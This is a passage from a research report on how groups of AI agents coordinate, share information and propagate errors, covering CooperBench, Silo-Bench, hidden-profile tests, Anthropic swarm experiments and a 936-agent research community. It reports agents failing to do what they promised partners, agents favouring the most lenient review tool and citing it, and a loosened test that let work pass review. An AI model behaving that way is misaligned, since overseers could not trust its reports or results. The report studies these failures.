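CooperBench tests whether two agents can produce changes that work together. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of the code and must each add a different feature. They work in separate containers and see only their own assignment, but they can message each other at any time. Khatua and colleagues confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for every set of features and checking that it passed all the tests. The features overlap by design, and the separate reference solutions conflict in 77.3 percent of the tasks.

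After both agents finish, the benchmark merges their code and runs the tests for both features. If an ordinary merge does not produce a program that passes, the benchmark tries keeping both agents' lines and then uses a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts. For comparison, a single agent implemented both features. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of completed tasks.

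| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is natural if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if the agents' parts had succeeded independently, at the rate implied by the two-agent result, four agents would have succeeded about 47 percent of the time. The further drop to 30 percent suggests that the agents interfered with one another, though 46 tasks is a small sample.

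Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the final success rate. For GPT-5, an ordinary merge produced a working program in 13.9 percent of tasks when the agents could not communicate and in 20.4 percent when they could. After the automatic clean-up, the success rate was 27.9 percent in both conditions. The agents had used their messages to avoid conflicts that a simple tool could repair.

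In one failed task, two agents were extending a function that sorts items into groups. The first was adding an option to make the grouping case-sensitive, and the second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The case-sensitive option should have been off by default, but the second agent reported it as on, and neither noticed the error. Khatua and colleagues describe this as successful spatial coordination (who edits which lines) but failed semantic coordination (what the code should do).

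Work could be lost even when Git reported no merge conflicts. In another task, one agent added functions for registering filters while the other rewrote the surrounding class, and the merged module lacked the new functions. In a manual review of 50 failures, Khatua and colleagues attributed 42 percent to agents that had been told of a partner's plans but acted as though the partner's code would not exist, and another 32 percent to agents that did not do what they had promised.

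CooperBench is harsher than ordinary development because neither agent ever sees the merged program, so neither can repair it. Carlini's agents pulled and merged each other's work and could run tests before pushing, so they had a chance to find broken calls. CooperBench's features are also small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and a developer would normally give two such closely related changes to one agent. The low success rates are therefore not a good estimate of how agents would do in a well-run laboratory. They do show that telling each other which lines they will edit is not enough when agents can't inspect the combined result.

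### A manager, separate branches and tests

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) presents a system that lets agents repair the combined program. Its manager, a coordinator in this report's terms, first works out which parts of the project depend on which others. It assigns a part to an "engineer" agent only when everything the part depends on is in main. Each engineer works in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits. The manager then tries to merge the commit. If git reports a conflict, the engineer that wrote the commit must pull the latest main, resolve the conflict and submit again.

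They tested the system on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents implement 16 Python libraries from a skeleton and a set of tests, and the score is the percentage of tests passed. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce research papers, and another model grades the code. Besides the manager, the teams had four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

| Benchmark | Model | Score, one agent | Score, team | Seconds, one agent | Seconds, team |
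|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 693 | 1,583 |
| Commit0-Lite | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 752 | 1,909 |
| Commit0-Lite | GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 871 | 1,388 |
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 1,804 | 2,080 |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2,525 | 3,042 |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1,178 | 1,449 |

The teams scored higher in every row, although the gain for GLM 4.7 on Commit0-Lite was not statistically significant. The improvements of 25.6 and 14.7 points in the paper's summary are for MiniMax 2.5 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were about 6 points, and the team cost roughly twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite. Doubling a single agent's step limit improved its score little and sometimes lowered it, so a larger budget probably doesn't fully explain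 the teams' advantage.

None of the teams was faster on average. The teams also scored higher, so dividing the times in the table would understate their speed-up. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a direct comparison is possible on three of the 16 libraries, where the single agent and the team both passed every test. The team took 2.6 to 3.0 times as long on these, a speed-up of less than 0.4. These libraries were easy for one agent, and a team might do better where there is more work to share. Geng and Neubig point out that although the engineers work at the same time, merging and testing remain sequential. In a large enough group, finished changes would wait in a queue.

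Claude Sonnet 4.5 engineers also scored higher when they worked in separate worktrees than when they shared one workspace and were told to keep to different files. On PaperBench, the shared workspace scored 55.5, slightly worse than a single agent's 57.2, while worktrees scored 63.3. On Commit0-Lite, where the file structure makes the division of work clearer, the shared workspace beat a single agent by 56.1 to 53.1, but worktrees raised the score to 59.1.

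On Commit0-Lite, performance rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, then fell with eight. In simpy, a library that Geng and Neubig examined closely, the team passed 92.1 percent of the tests with four engineers and 44.3 percent with eight. Each of the four engineers had its own files, but when there were eight, the manager gave several of them different functions in the same file, and their changes became hard to combine.

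That explanation is plausible, but results also varied a lot between runs of the same size. On another library, minitorch, one run passed 8.7 percent of the tests and another 34.3 percent. Only the better run had an engineer assigned to a file that much of the library depended on. A single comparison of four engineers with eight can't separate the effect of group size from luck in how the manager divides the work.

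### Newer models and larger groups

Most of these measurements involve models from 2025, and newer models may well handle shared code better. Anthropic compared five of its models by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm had a forum, a shared repository and 12 hours. Some swarms formed their own teams, some received prescribed roles, and others took assignments from an agent that acted as chief executive, but these differences had little effect.

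Anthropic measured what fraction of the pull requests the agents merged and how much they worked on each other's files. If an agent wrote a fraction p of a file, the others' share of that file is 1 − p. The agent's code-sharing score is the average of these shares over all its files, with each file weighted by p:

C = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20 percent of another scores 0.16/1.2, or about 0.13. If it had written half of each, it would score 0.5. A swarm's score is the median of its agents' scores.

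The fraction of pull requests merged fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, or about 11 and 12 per agent, but they closed few of them. Agents edited the same files and often abandoned their changes when these conflicted, so much of the swarms' code never reached the game.

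Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, was the only one with both a high merge rate and a relatively large amount of shared code, though code sharing was low for all the models, according to Anthropic's chart.

Keeping agents to separate files is a reasonable strategy, and Geng and Neubig's manager tries to impose it. It works well when a project has as many separable parts as agents. When progress depends on one central file, as in minitorch, giving that file a single owner avoids merge conflicts, but the other agents may have to wait. Separate ownership also does not prevent semantic conflicts between files, such as a call to a function that another agent has renamed.

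Sonnet 5's result suggests that better models can overcome some of the problem rather than just avoid it. But a high merge rate doesn't mean the merged program works. All the swarms produced bad games, which ran too fast for human players and had incomprehensible interfaces. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the models' poor taste, but its two measures don't show how much semantic conflicts contributed. The test also didn't compare the time a swarm needed with the time one agent would need to make an equally good game.

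Research has an advantage over building a game because most experiments never have to be merged. An agent can try an idea in its own copy of the training code and discard the copy if the idea fails. Merging becomes difficult when several ideas succeed in incompatible versions of the code, as happened with the isolated agents in AutoScientists. Even when the code merges, two changes that each improve a model may not improve it together, and finding out may require another training run. Testing a merge can therefore take a research group hours of compute, while a software team might need only minutes.

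## Information that does not reach the agent who needs it

Git reports merge conflicts, but no tool reports when one agent knows something another needs. A group of agents can have all the facts required for a decision and still decide wrongly, because the facts are spread across different agents' contexts.

### Three clues to a failed training run

Suppose three agents investigate a training run whose loss (the model's error on its training text) fell steadily until step 40,000 and then shot up. All three know that the run used a higher learning rate than usual, which is a common cause of such failures. Each also has one clue of its own:

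- Agent A knows that an earlier run with the same learning rate and data passed step 40,000 without trouble.
- Agent B knows that a machine failed at step 40,000 and that the run restarted from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.
- Agent C knows that the code for saving checkpoints stores the weights but omits the optimiser's state, the running averages that determine the size of each update.

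Together, the clues suggest that the restart erased the running averages and that the updates after it were the wrong size. The agents need all three clues to see this. Without A's, the learning rate is still the more likely cause. Without B's, the agents have no reason to think the run ever loaded a checkpoint, and without C's, the restart looks routine.

If the agents discuss only what they all know, they will probably blame the learning rate, lower it and start again. If no machine fails this time, the new run will succeed and seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis. The developer will then keep using a lower learning rate than it needs, and the fault in the checkpoint code will remain until the next restart.

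### From one agent's context to another's decision

Agent C's clue helps only if C notices that it matters and writes it down. Another agent must then read it, believe it and combine it with the other clues.

C may not notice the omission because it does not affect C's own work. If C read the checkpoint code to evaluate a finished model, it needed only the weights. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to pick out facts that matter to a team. It used decision problems built from legal, financial, medical and software documents, and identified a minimal set of facts needed to solve each one. Across eight models, teams whose members each received one of these facts succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model that received them all. When the members had to find their facts in the source documents, success fell by another 19.9 points. Some of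 this second drop is not due to teamwork, since a single agent would also miss facts in long documents.

Even if C writes a note, it may leave out what B needs. "Checkpoints load correctly" doesn't help B if it is true only of the weights. Agents also lose information when they report conclusions instead of observations. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent will correctly estimate a 50 percent chance of a match, whatever it has seen, so exchanging estimates gives them no new information. On a set of order-checking problems, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to one model gave it in all 60.

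A coordinator's questions can also limit what an agent reports. In the financial problems, Park and colleagues found that agents left out relevant facts when the coordinator asked about only part of what they knew. If a coordinator asks C whether the evaluations are working, C may answer accurately without mentioning the optimiser.

When agents work at the same time, a good note may still arrive too late. B may have checked the forum just before C posted, as happened with the claims in the CORAL run. The note may also be surrounded by distracting messages, which become a bigger problem as the group grows. In one test on tax problems, Park and colleagues gave some agents source documents that contained none of the key facts. The team succeeded in 21.2 percent of cases when the final decision-maker saw these agents' messages and in 68.9 percent when the experimenters removed them. The messages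 containing the key facts were the same both times. The test does not show whether the length or the content of the extra messages caused the harm.

B also has to believe C's note. If the other agents already agree on the learning rate, B may treat the note as a minor detail. But an agent that accepted every dissenting note would also accept false ones.

Finally, some agent must connect the missing optimiser state with the restart, and it may fail to do so even if it receives all the information. Chu and Shen sent a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code, and the model found the requested entry in 22 of 25 cases. When allowed more reasoning, it found the entry in all 25.

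### Silo-Bench

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how the loss changes with group size and the kind of problem. The benchmark generates the data for a problem, divides it equally and gives one share to each agent. The total data grows with the group, so each agent's share stays about the same size. The instructions state that no agent has enough information to solve the task alone, but they assign no roles. Agents have up to 100 rounds to communicate, and a message sent in one round arrives at the start of the next. Each agent must submit an answer, after which it receives no more messages.

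The 30 tasks fall into three levels, according to how the data must travel:

- **Level I (aggregation).** Each agent summarises its own share and one agent combines the summaries, for example to find the largest number in the whole set.
- **Level II (mesh).** Each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. To compute a running total, for example, an agent needs the sum of everything before its own share.
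- **Level III (global shuffle).** Any agent may need data from any other, as when the group sorts one long list.

Liu and colleagues tested three open models in groups of 2 to 100 agents. The agents communicated by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, depending on the run. The researchers ran each combination of task and set-up once, for a total of 1,620 runs.

The success rate, SR, is the share of agents that submit the correct answer. To find out how much of it a group loses by dividing the data, the experiment also gave all the data to a single agent:

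Loss(k) = 1 − SR(k agents) / SR(one agent with everything)

If one agent with all the data succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the rate falls to 41 percent when the data is split evenly between two agents, the loss is 1 − 41/80, or 49 percent. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell shows the single agent's success rate, then the group's, with the loss in brackets.

| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
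|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 → 82.0 (15%) | 90.0 → 62.0 (31%) | 80.0 → 41.0 (49%) |
| 5 | 93.3 → 65.0 (30%) | 70.0 → 47.0 (33%) | 73.3 → 22.0 (70%) |
| 10 | 76.7 → 51.3 (33%) | 73.3 → 22.0 (70%) | 60.0 → 9.0 (85%) |
| 20 | 63.3 → 48.0 (24%) | 36.7 → 14.0 (62%) | 43.3 → 7.0 (84%) |
| 50 | 33.3 → 18.0 (46%) | 30.0 → 6.0 (80%) | 26.7 → 0.0 (100%) |
| 100 | 20.0 → 10.0 (50%) | 13.3 → 5.0 (62%) | 10.0 → 0.0 (100%) |

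With two agents, the success rate was 15 to 49 percent lower than with one, depending on the level. With fifty agents, it was 80 percent lower on Level II and zero on Level III.

The single-agent baseline is needed because the problems get harder as the data grows. On Level III, one agent's success rate fell from 80 to 10 percent even though it never had to communicate. The loss measures only the further drop from dividing the same data among several agents. It would be zero at every group size if larger groups failed only because their problems were harder.

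The figures for the largest groups are less precise than they look. With 100 agents, the 100 percent loss on Level III is a fall in the success rate from 10 percent to zero. The fall in the Level II loss between 50 and 100 agents may well be chance, since both success rates were very low. The measure also puts groups at somewhat of a disadvantage, because every agent in a group has to end up with the answer, while a single agent doesn't have to share it. This can't explain the zeros on Level III, because the success rate would have been 2 percent if even one agent in each group of 50 had been right.

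DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models, still had a success rate of 40.6 percent on the easier Level I tasks with 100 agents, but it too fell to zero on Level III with 50 or more. All three models date from 2025.

The logs show several kinds of failure, which often occurred together. In 37 percent of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 submitted its answer with data from only 28 agents. Agents submitted conflicting answers in 30 percent of the runs, and in 29 percent an agent received all the data but made an error in the calculation.

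Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to combine what they have gathered. They point out that many wrong answers were nearly right. But an agent that has only most of the numbers can also give a nearly correct average, and the most common failure was submitting too early. The results fit a mixture of missing information and poor reasoning better than poor reasoning alone.

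### Groups that settle on what everyone already knows

Unlike agents in Silo-Bench, agents in a hidden-profile task do not know that the others hold data they need. The facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option, while the facts that individual members hold would reveal the right one if combined. The failed training run has this structure, with the high learning rate as the misleading shared fact.

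Anthropic ran such a test with groups of four agents choosing between two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. After a discussion, each agent voted, and the group succeeded if a majority chose the right option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other Claude models succeeded 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. By the Silo-Bench measure, Mythos 5 lost about 15 percent and the other models roughly 64 to 83 percent.

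People have the same difficulty. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), summarising the research in *Consilience*, write that groups talk much more about facts that all members know than about facts that only one member knows. They are also much less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone has all the facts. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced these problems, called hidden profiles, in 1985, and a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed the pattern across many later studies.

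*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested both people and GPT-4.1 agents on three of these tasks. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts from the start. It raised the agents' accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for agents that had all the facts. Discussion thus closed about 54 percent of the gap for people and 31 percent for the agents.

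*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) also compared people with agents on logic puzzles. The agents followed majorities more often than people did, settled on an answer earlier and were less likely to bring up a choice that only one member had made. However, the study used small open models, and the "unique information" in its puzzles was a member's initial answer, not a separate fact.

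Li and colleagues then tested which step fails. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right only 3.7 percent of the time. When the experimenters attached everything each agent knew to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6 percent. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, but they often failed to share them. Instructing the agents to share all information was much less effective, raising accuracy only to 46.7 percent on the three tasks also given to people.

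The different findings probably reflect different tasks. Silo-Bench agents know they must collect data and then calculate an exact answer from it. Agents in a hidden-profile task have an easy inference to make but no sign that any information is missing. Research can be difficult in both ways, because an agent may not know that a relevant result exists and may misinterpret it even after finding it.

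It is uncertain how much of the problem better models will solve. Li and colleagues tested 15 models and found that neither a model's size nor its skill at solving the tasks on its own reliably predicted how well a group would do. But Anthropic reports that performance rose with model intelligence, and the result for Mythos 5 is encouraging. However, Babu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 43 percent after a turn-taking discussion between agents, compared with 95 percent when given all the facts.

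### Copies that start from the same context

All these experiments divide the information among agents on purpose, which is the main limit on how far their results apply to research. A developer could start every copy with the same papers, code and past results, so that at first no copy would know anything the others didn't.

The copies' contexts would diverge as soon as they began work, because each would read different files and see different results. C could find its clue this way on the first day. But none of the experiments measures how quickly decisive facts become split among copies in a real project, or how often the shared evidence is misleading. Li and colleagues generated 200 candidate tasks and kept the 57 that single agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. In ordinary research, the shared evidence will often favour the right answer.

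Unlike the agents in hidden-profile tasks, research agents can also test their conclusions. Deliberately restarting a short run would expose the checkpoint fault in the example, but an agent would first have to suspect the fault.

The single-agent baseline in these tests is given every fact, whereas a single research agent would have to run the experiments and read the logs one after another. A group of agents may therefore finish sooner, even if it loses some accuracy. Silo-Bench measures losses of accuracy, so multiplying them by the number of agents does not give a speed-up.

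### Larger context windows and shared logs

A context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. With a large enough window, one agent could read everything that A, B and C had read, and the diagnosis would no longer depend on communication. But *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) points out that for a large group, the constraints that lead developers to use several agents often rule out sharing everything.

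Lack of space was not the main problem in Silo-Bench either. On average, the agents used between 2 and 8 percent of a 128,000-token context window. Single agents also struggled with data that should usually have fitted. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded only 10 to 20 percent of the time with 100 shares of data, which at the average of about 312 tokens per share would take up some 31,000 tokens, a quarter of the window.

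Shared logs would help with facts that software can record automatically. In the example, the experiment log would contain A's clue and the hardware log would contain B's, even if neither agent thought its clue was important. C's clue is an omission in the code, so it would appear in a log only if C noticed it and wrote it down.

Agents would still have to look in the right place. In Silo-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.1 groups had a success rate of 31.5 percent when they communicated through shared files, 38.9 percent with direct messages, and 40.4 percent with broadcasts. The ability to search may help when agents use it. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), agents with unequal knowledge consistently did better when they could explore for themselves than when they had to rely on what others told them.

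As a log grows, someone also has to decide what to keep visible. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) finds that neither rarity nor relevance is a safe rule for choosing which facts a group of agents should remember. It also advises against presenting the number of agents that stated a fact as evidence for it unless their sources are independent. If 30 copies blame the learning rate after reading the same summary, a log that displays "30 agents agree" would make C's single note even easier to dismiss.

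## Errors that spread from one agent to the others

Agents share discoveries through the forum, shared code and common record, and their mistakes spread the same way. If other agents accept a wrong result, they may spend hours on work that depends on it.

### How a local mistake becomes a shared premise

Suppose an agent reports that a new way of filtering training data raises a model's test score by two points. The agent has overlooked that some test questions also appear in the filtered data, so the model has memorised part of the test. The other agents read the report and add the filter to their training scripts so that they start from the best version so far. One agent then compares learning rates and another batch sizes. Both may run their comparisons correctly and still choose settings that mainly help the model memorise test questions.

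Later checks can easily miss the mistake. An agent that repeats the original run with a new random seed will see much the same gain because it uses the same data and test. An agent that reviews the learning-rate experiment will probably check whether the comparison was fair, not whether the filter works. After a few rounds, the filter is part of the starting code, and no agent has a reason to question it.

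If each accepted result is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, all k results behind a conclusion are right with probability (1 − e)^k. If e is 5 percent, that probability is about 60 percent for ten results and 36 percent for twenty. The same arithmetic applies to an agent working alone, but a mistake wastes more work in a group. If 50 agents each build on the faulty filter for six hours before one of them notices, the group may have to redo up to 300 agent-hours of work.

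*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) finds a similar problem in software. Agents' code that had passed verification was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. The problem came from mistakes that an agent did not notice and built all its later work on. Agents that reviewed code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

An approval can also hide a mistake from the next agent. In one test scenario in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a senior engineer had loosened a software test so that it accepted 784 as well as 576. A small model, Qwen3-14B, approved the work without looking at the commit log. Claude Fable 5.1 then took over the approved work, found the edit in the log and told the team that the tests passed only because of it. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed the problem, because the fault was in the test.

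### Google's comparison of five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how the arrangement of a group affects its results. The researchers, mostly at Google, compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In the centralised arrangement, a coordinator divides the task, checks what the agents return and combines it.
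- In the decentralised arrangement, the agents debate with one another in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- The hybrid arrangement has a coordinator but also lets the agents message each other.

They ran these arrangements with nine models on four benchmarks and with eight models on two more, making 260 configurations. The main comparison used groups of up to four agents. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. A group had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent, so each member had less than an agent working alone.

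The table shows how the success rate changed relative to a single agent. On the financial tasks, for example, it rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent with a coordinator, a relative gain of 80.8 percent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
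| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised groups did best on web research, gaining 9.2 percent, and on office tasks, gaining 5.6 percent. Every kind of group did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, with losses of 39 to 70 percent.

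The financial tasks divide easily because one agent can study regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third assesses operations. PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did necessary work. The group then spent much of its limited budget on messages.

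PlanCraft therefore mainly shows what happens when steps must be done in order and agents split a budget, not how errors spread between agents. A developer with spare processors could give every copy a full budget, which might reduce the losses but would still add little speed.

The study's most robust finding was that using a group of agents brought diminishing returns once a single agent succeeded on about 45 percent of tasks. This pattern held after corrections for testing many hypotheses and for having only six benchmarks, while most of the others failed at least one of these corrections. A statistical model fitted to the results identified the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, but it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in success rates.

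Two of the benchmarks used 20 tasks per configuration, so individual results on them are uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The strongest models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Newer models will pass the 45 percent mark on more of these tasks, which would leave less for groups of agents to add, although developers will also give the models harder tasks.

### Two measures of error amplification

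Kim and colleagues use two measures of error amplification, which are easy to confuse. The task-level factor compares failure rates:

A_task = E_group / E_single

where E is the share of tasks that the group or the single agent fails. A factor above 1 means that the group fails more often. The trace-level factor estimates how much extra computation results from coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' logs (traces).

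The trace-level factors below are the paper's own. The task-level factors follow from its average success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level factor, but by these averages only the factor for independent agents falls in that range. The other arrangements failed about as often as a single agent.

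The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many errors. A single agent failed 53.4 percent of the tasks, so even a group that failed every task would have a task-level factor of only 1.9. The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret for independent agents. They exchange no messages, so their mistakes go straight into the joined output instead of passing from agent to agent, and the paper's classification of errors records no coordination failures for them. In the statistical model, the factor had no significant effect on success by itself.

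The rates of particular errors are more informative. Independent agents omitted needed context at a rate of 24.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for centralised groups, and their rate of logical contradiction was 16.8 percent, compared with 9.1 percent. Hybrid groups had a numerical error rate of 26.4 percent, above the single agent's range of 20.9 to 24.1 percent, which Kim and colleagues attribute to propagated rounding errors. Those errors are closer to the faulty data filter, since one agent's wrong number enters another's calculation.

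Arrangements with checking reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7 percent, while independent agents made 4.6 percent more than a single agent. This supports using a reviewer, but a coordinator also divides the task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of review. Fewer factual errors also did not lead to more finished work on average. Centralised groups succeeded on 46.3 percent of tasks, almost exactly the single agent's rate.

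### The MAST taxonomy

Kim and colleagues built their classification of failures on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. MAST lists 14 failure modes in three groups: specification failures, such as an agent departing from its assigned task; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's message; and verification failures, such as accepting a result after an inadequate check.

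Annotators labelled the failures in traces of multi-agent runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they actually agreed 94 percent of the time. The categories are therefore clear enough for different people to apply consistently.

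MAST first appeared in March 2025 and tested models that are now old, so the frequency of each failure has probably changed. Its categories also describe individual failures better than chains of them. In the data-filter example, the first agent makes a mistake, a reviewer misses it, and other agents waste their time on otherwise sound experiments. Someone who labelled only the last agent's trace might find nothing wrong.

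### Why many copies check each other poorly

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that agents can "reproduce shared systematic errors". Errors that all copies of an agent share do not average out, even if a developer asks a thousand copies to review an important result.

Suppose n reviewers each estimate how much a change improves a model. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

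σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between the copies' errors is ρ = 0.2, ten copies are equivalent to 3.6 independent reviewers, a hundred to 4.8, and a thousand to just under 5. The limit is 1/ρ, which is 5 here. The formula is Amdahl's law with ρ in place of the serial share. Adding reviewers reduces the part of the error that differs between them but not the part they share.

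The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and ρ surely depends on what the copies are checking. Copies may make arithmetic mistakes in different places, so ρ could be low for those errors. But if the model misunderstands a statistical method, nearly every copy will too. Reviewers with different underlying models, data or tools should have a lower ρ, which may help more than adding hundreds of copies of the same reviewer.

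The same limit applies when reviewers only accept or reject a result. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of flaws. If the misses are independent, five reviewers will all miss a given flaw only 0.24 percent of the time. But if the reviewers are copies of a model that never detects a particular 20 percent of flaws, even a thousand of them will miss those flaws.

Agents may also choose which review to believe. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. For one paper, the agent's own reviews over ten rounds of revision were mostly "weak reject", milder than the human verdict. The agents also consulted several outside review tools, gave too much weight to the most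 lenient one and cited it in their final reports. The reviews found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them.

### A research community of 936 agents

An experiment on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, tested agent review on a much larger scale. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), 35 laboratories ran nearly a thousand agents on the site from 19 August to 12 November 2026. People set the broad themes, computing resources and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and experiments. They produced 936 studies with code and data. Two AI judges, who did not know which papers came from agents, scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human preprints on a scale of 10:

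| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gap in novelty looks small on this scale, but Times Higher Education reports that 89 percent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 percent of the agents' papers. Left to themselves, the agents clustered around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Copies in other groups have also chosen work similar to each other's.

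Each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication, while exchanging criticism, scripts and protocols with others. The community sent about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. Agents often retracted mistaken claims before publication. One posted an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" as soon as it found the error. Yet the researchers concluded that interaction among the agents was not enough to ensure rigour. Reviewers who relied on a paper's text alone overlooked errors in the experimental code.

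This makes the high scores for rigour less convincing. The AI judges also based their ratings on text. A judge that reads only a paper's account of its experiment can't tell whether the code matches that account, so a careful description of a faulty experiment could score well.

In the final week, one laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers reran the code on the original data and found flaws that text-only review had missed. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that testing important review comments by running code and checking data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026) gives the same figure, but this is not independent confirmation because both articles draw on the Israeli science site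 Hayadan.

The 156 cases involved important criticisms and were not a random sample, so 49 percent is not an error rate for all 936 studies. The news reports also leave some doubt about whether the reversed conclusion was always the study's or sometimes the reviewer's. In either case, the figure suggests that reading the code and running it often lead to different verdicts.

The preprint had not passed peer review when these reports appeared. It covers only computational research, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened. The experiment apparently had no comparison community without shared messages, so it cannot show how communication between agents affected the speed at which errors spread. Agents preferred to cite work from their own group, which suggests one route for errors, since other agents in the group would have been especially likely to use a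 mistaken result.

### One source that lies

A research group would be safer if each agent could recognise an unreliable colleague. Anthropic tested whether a listener agent could do this while making ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe directly. Four scripted "scouts" each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

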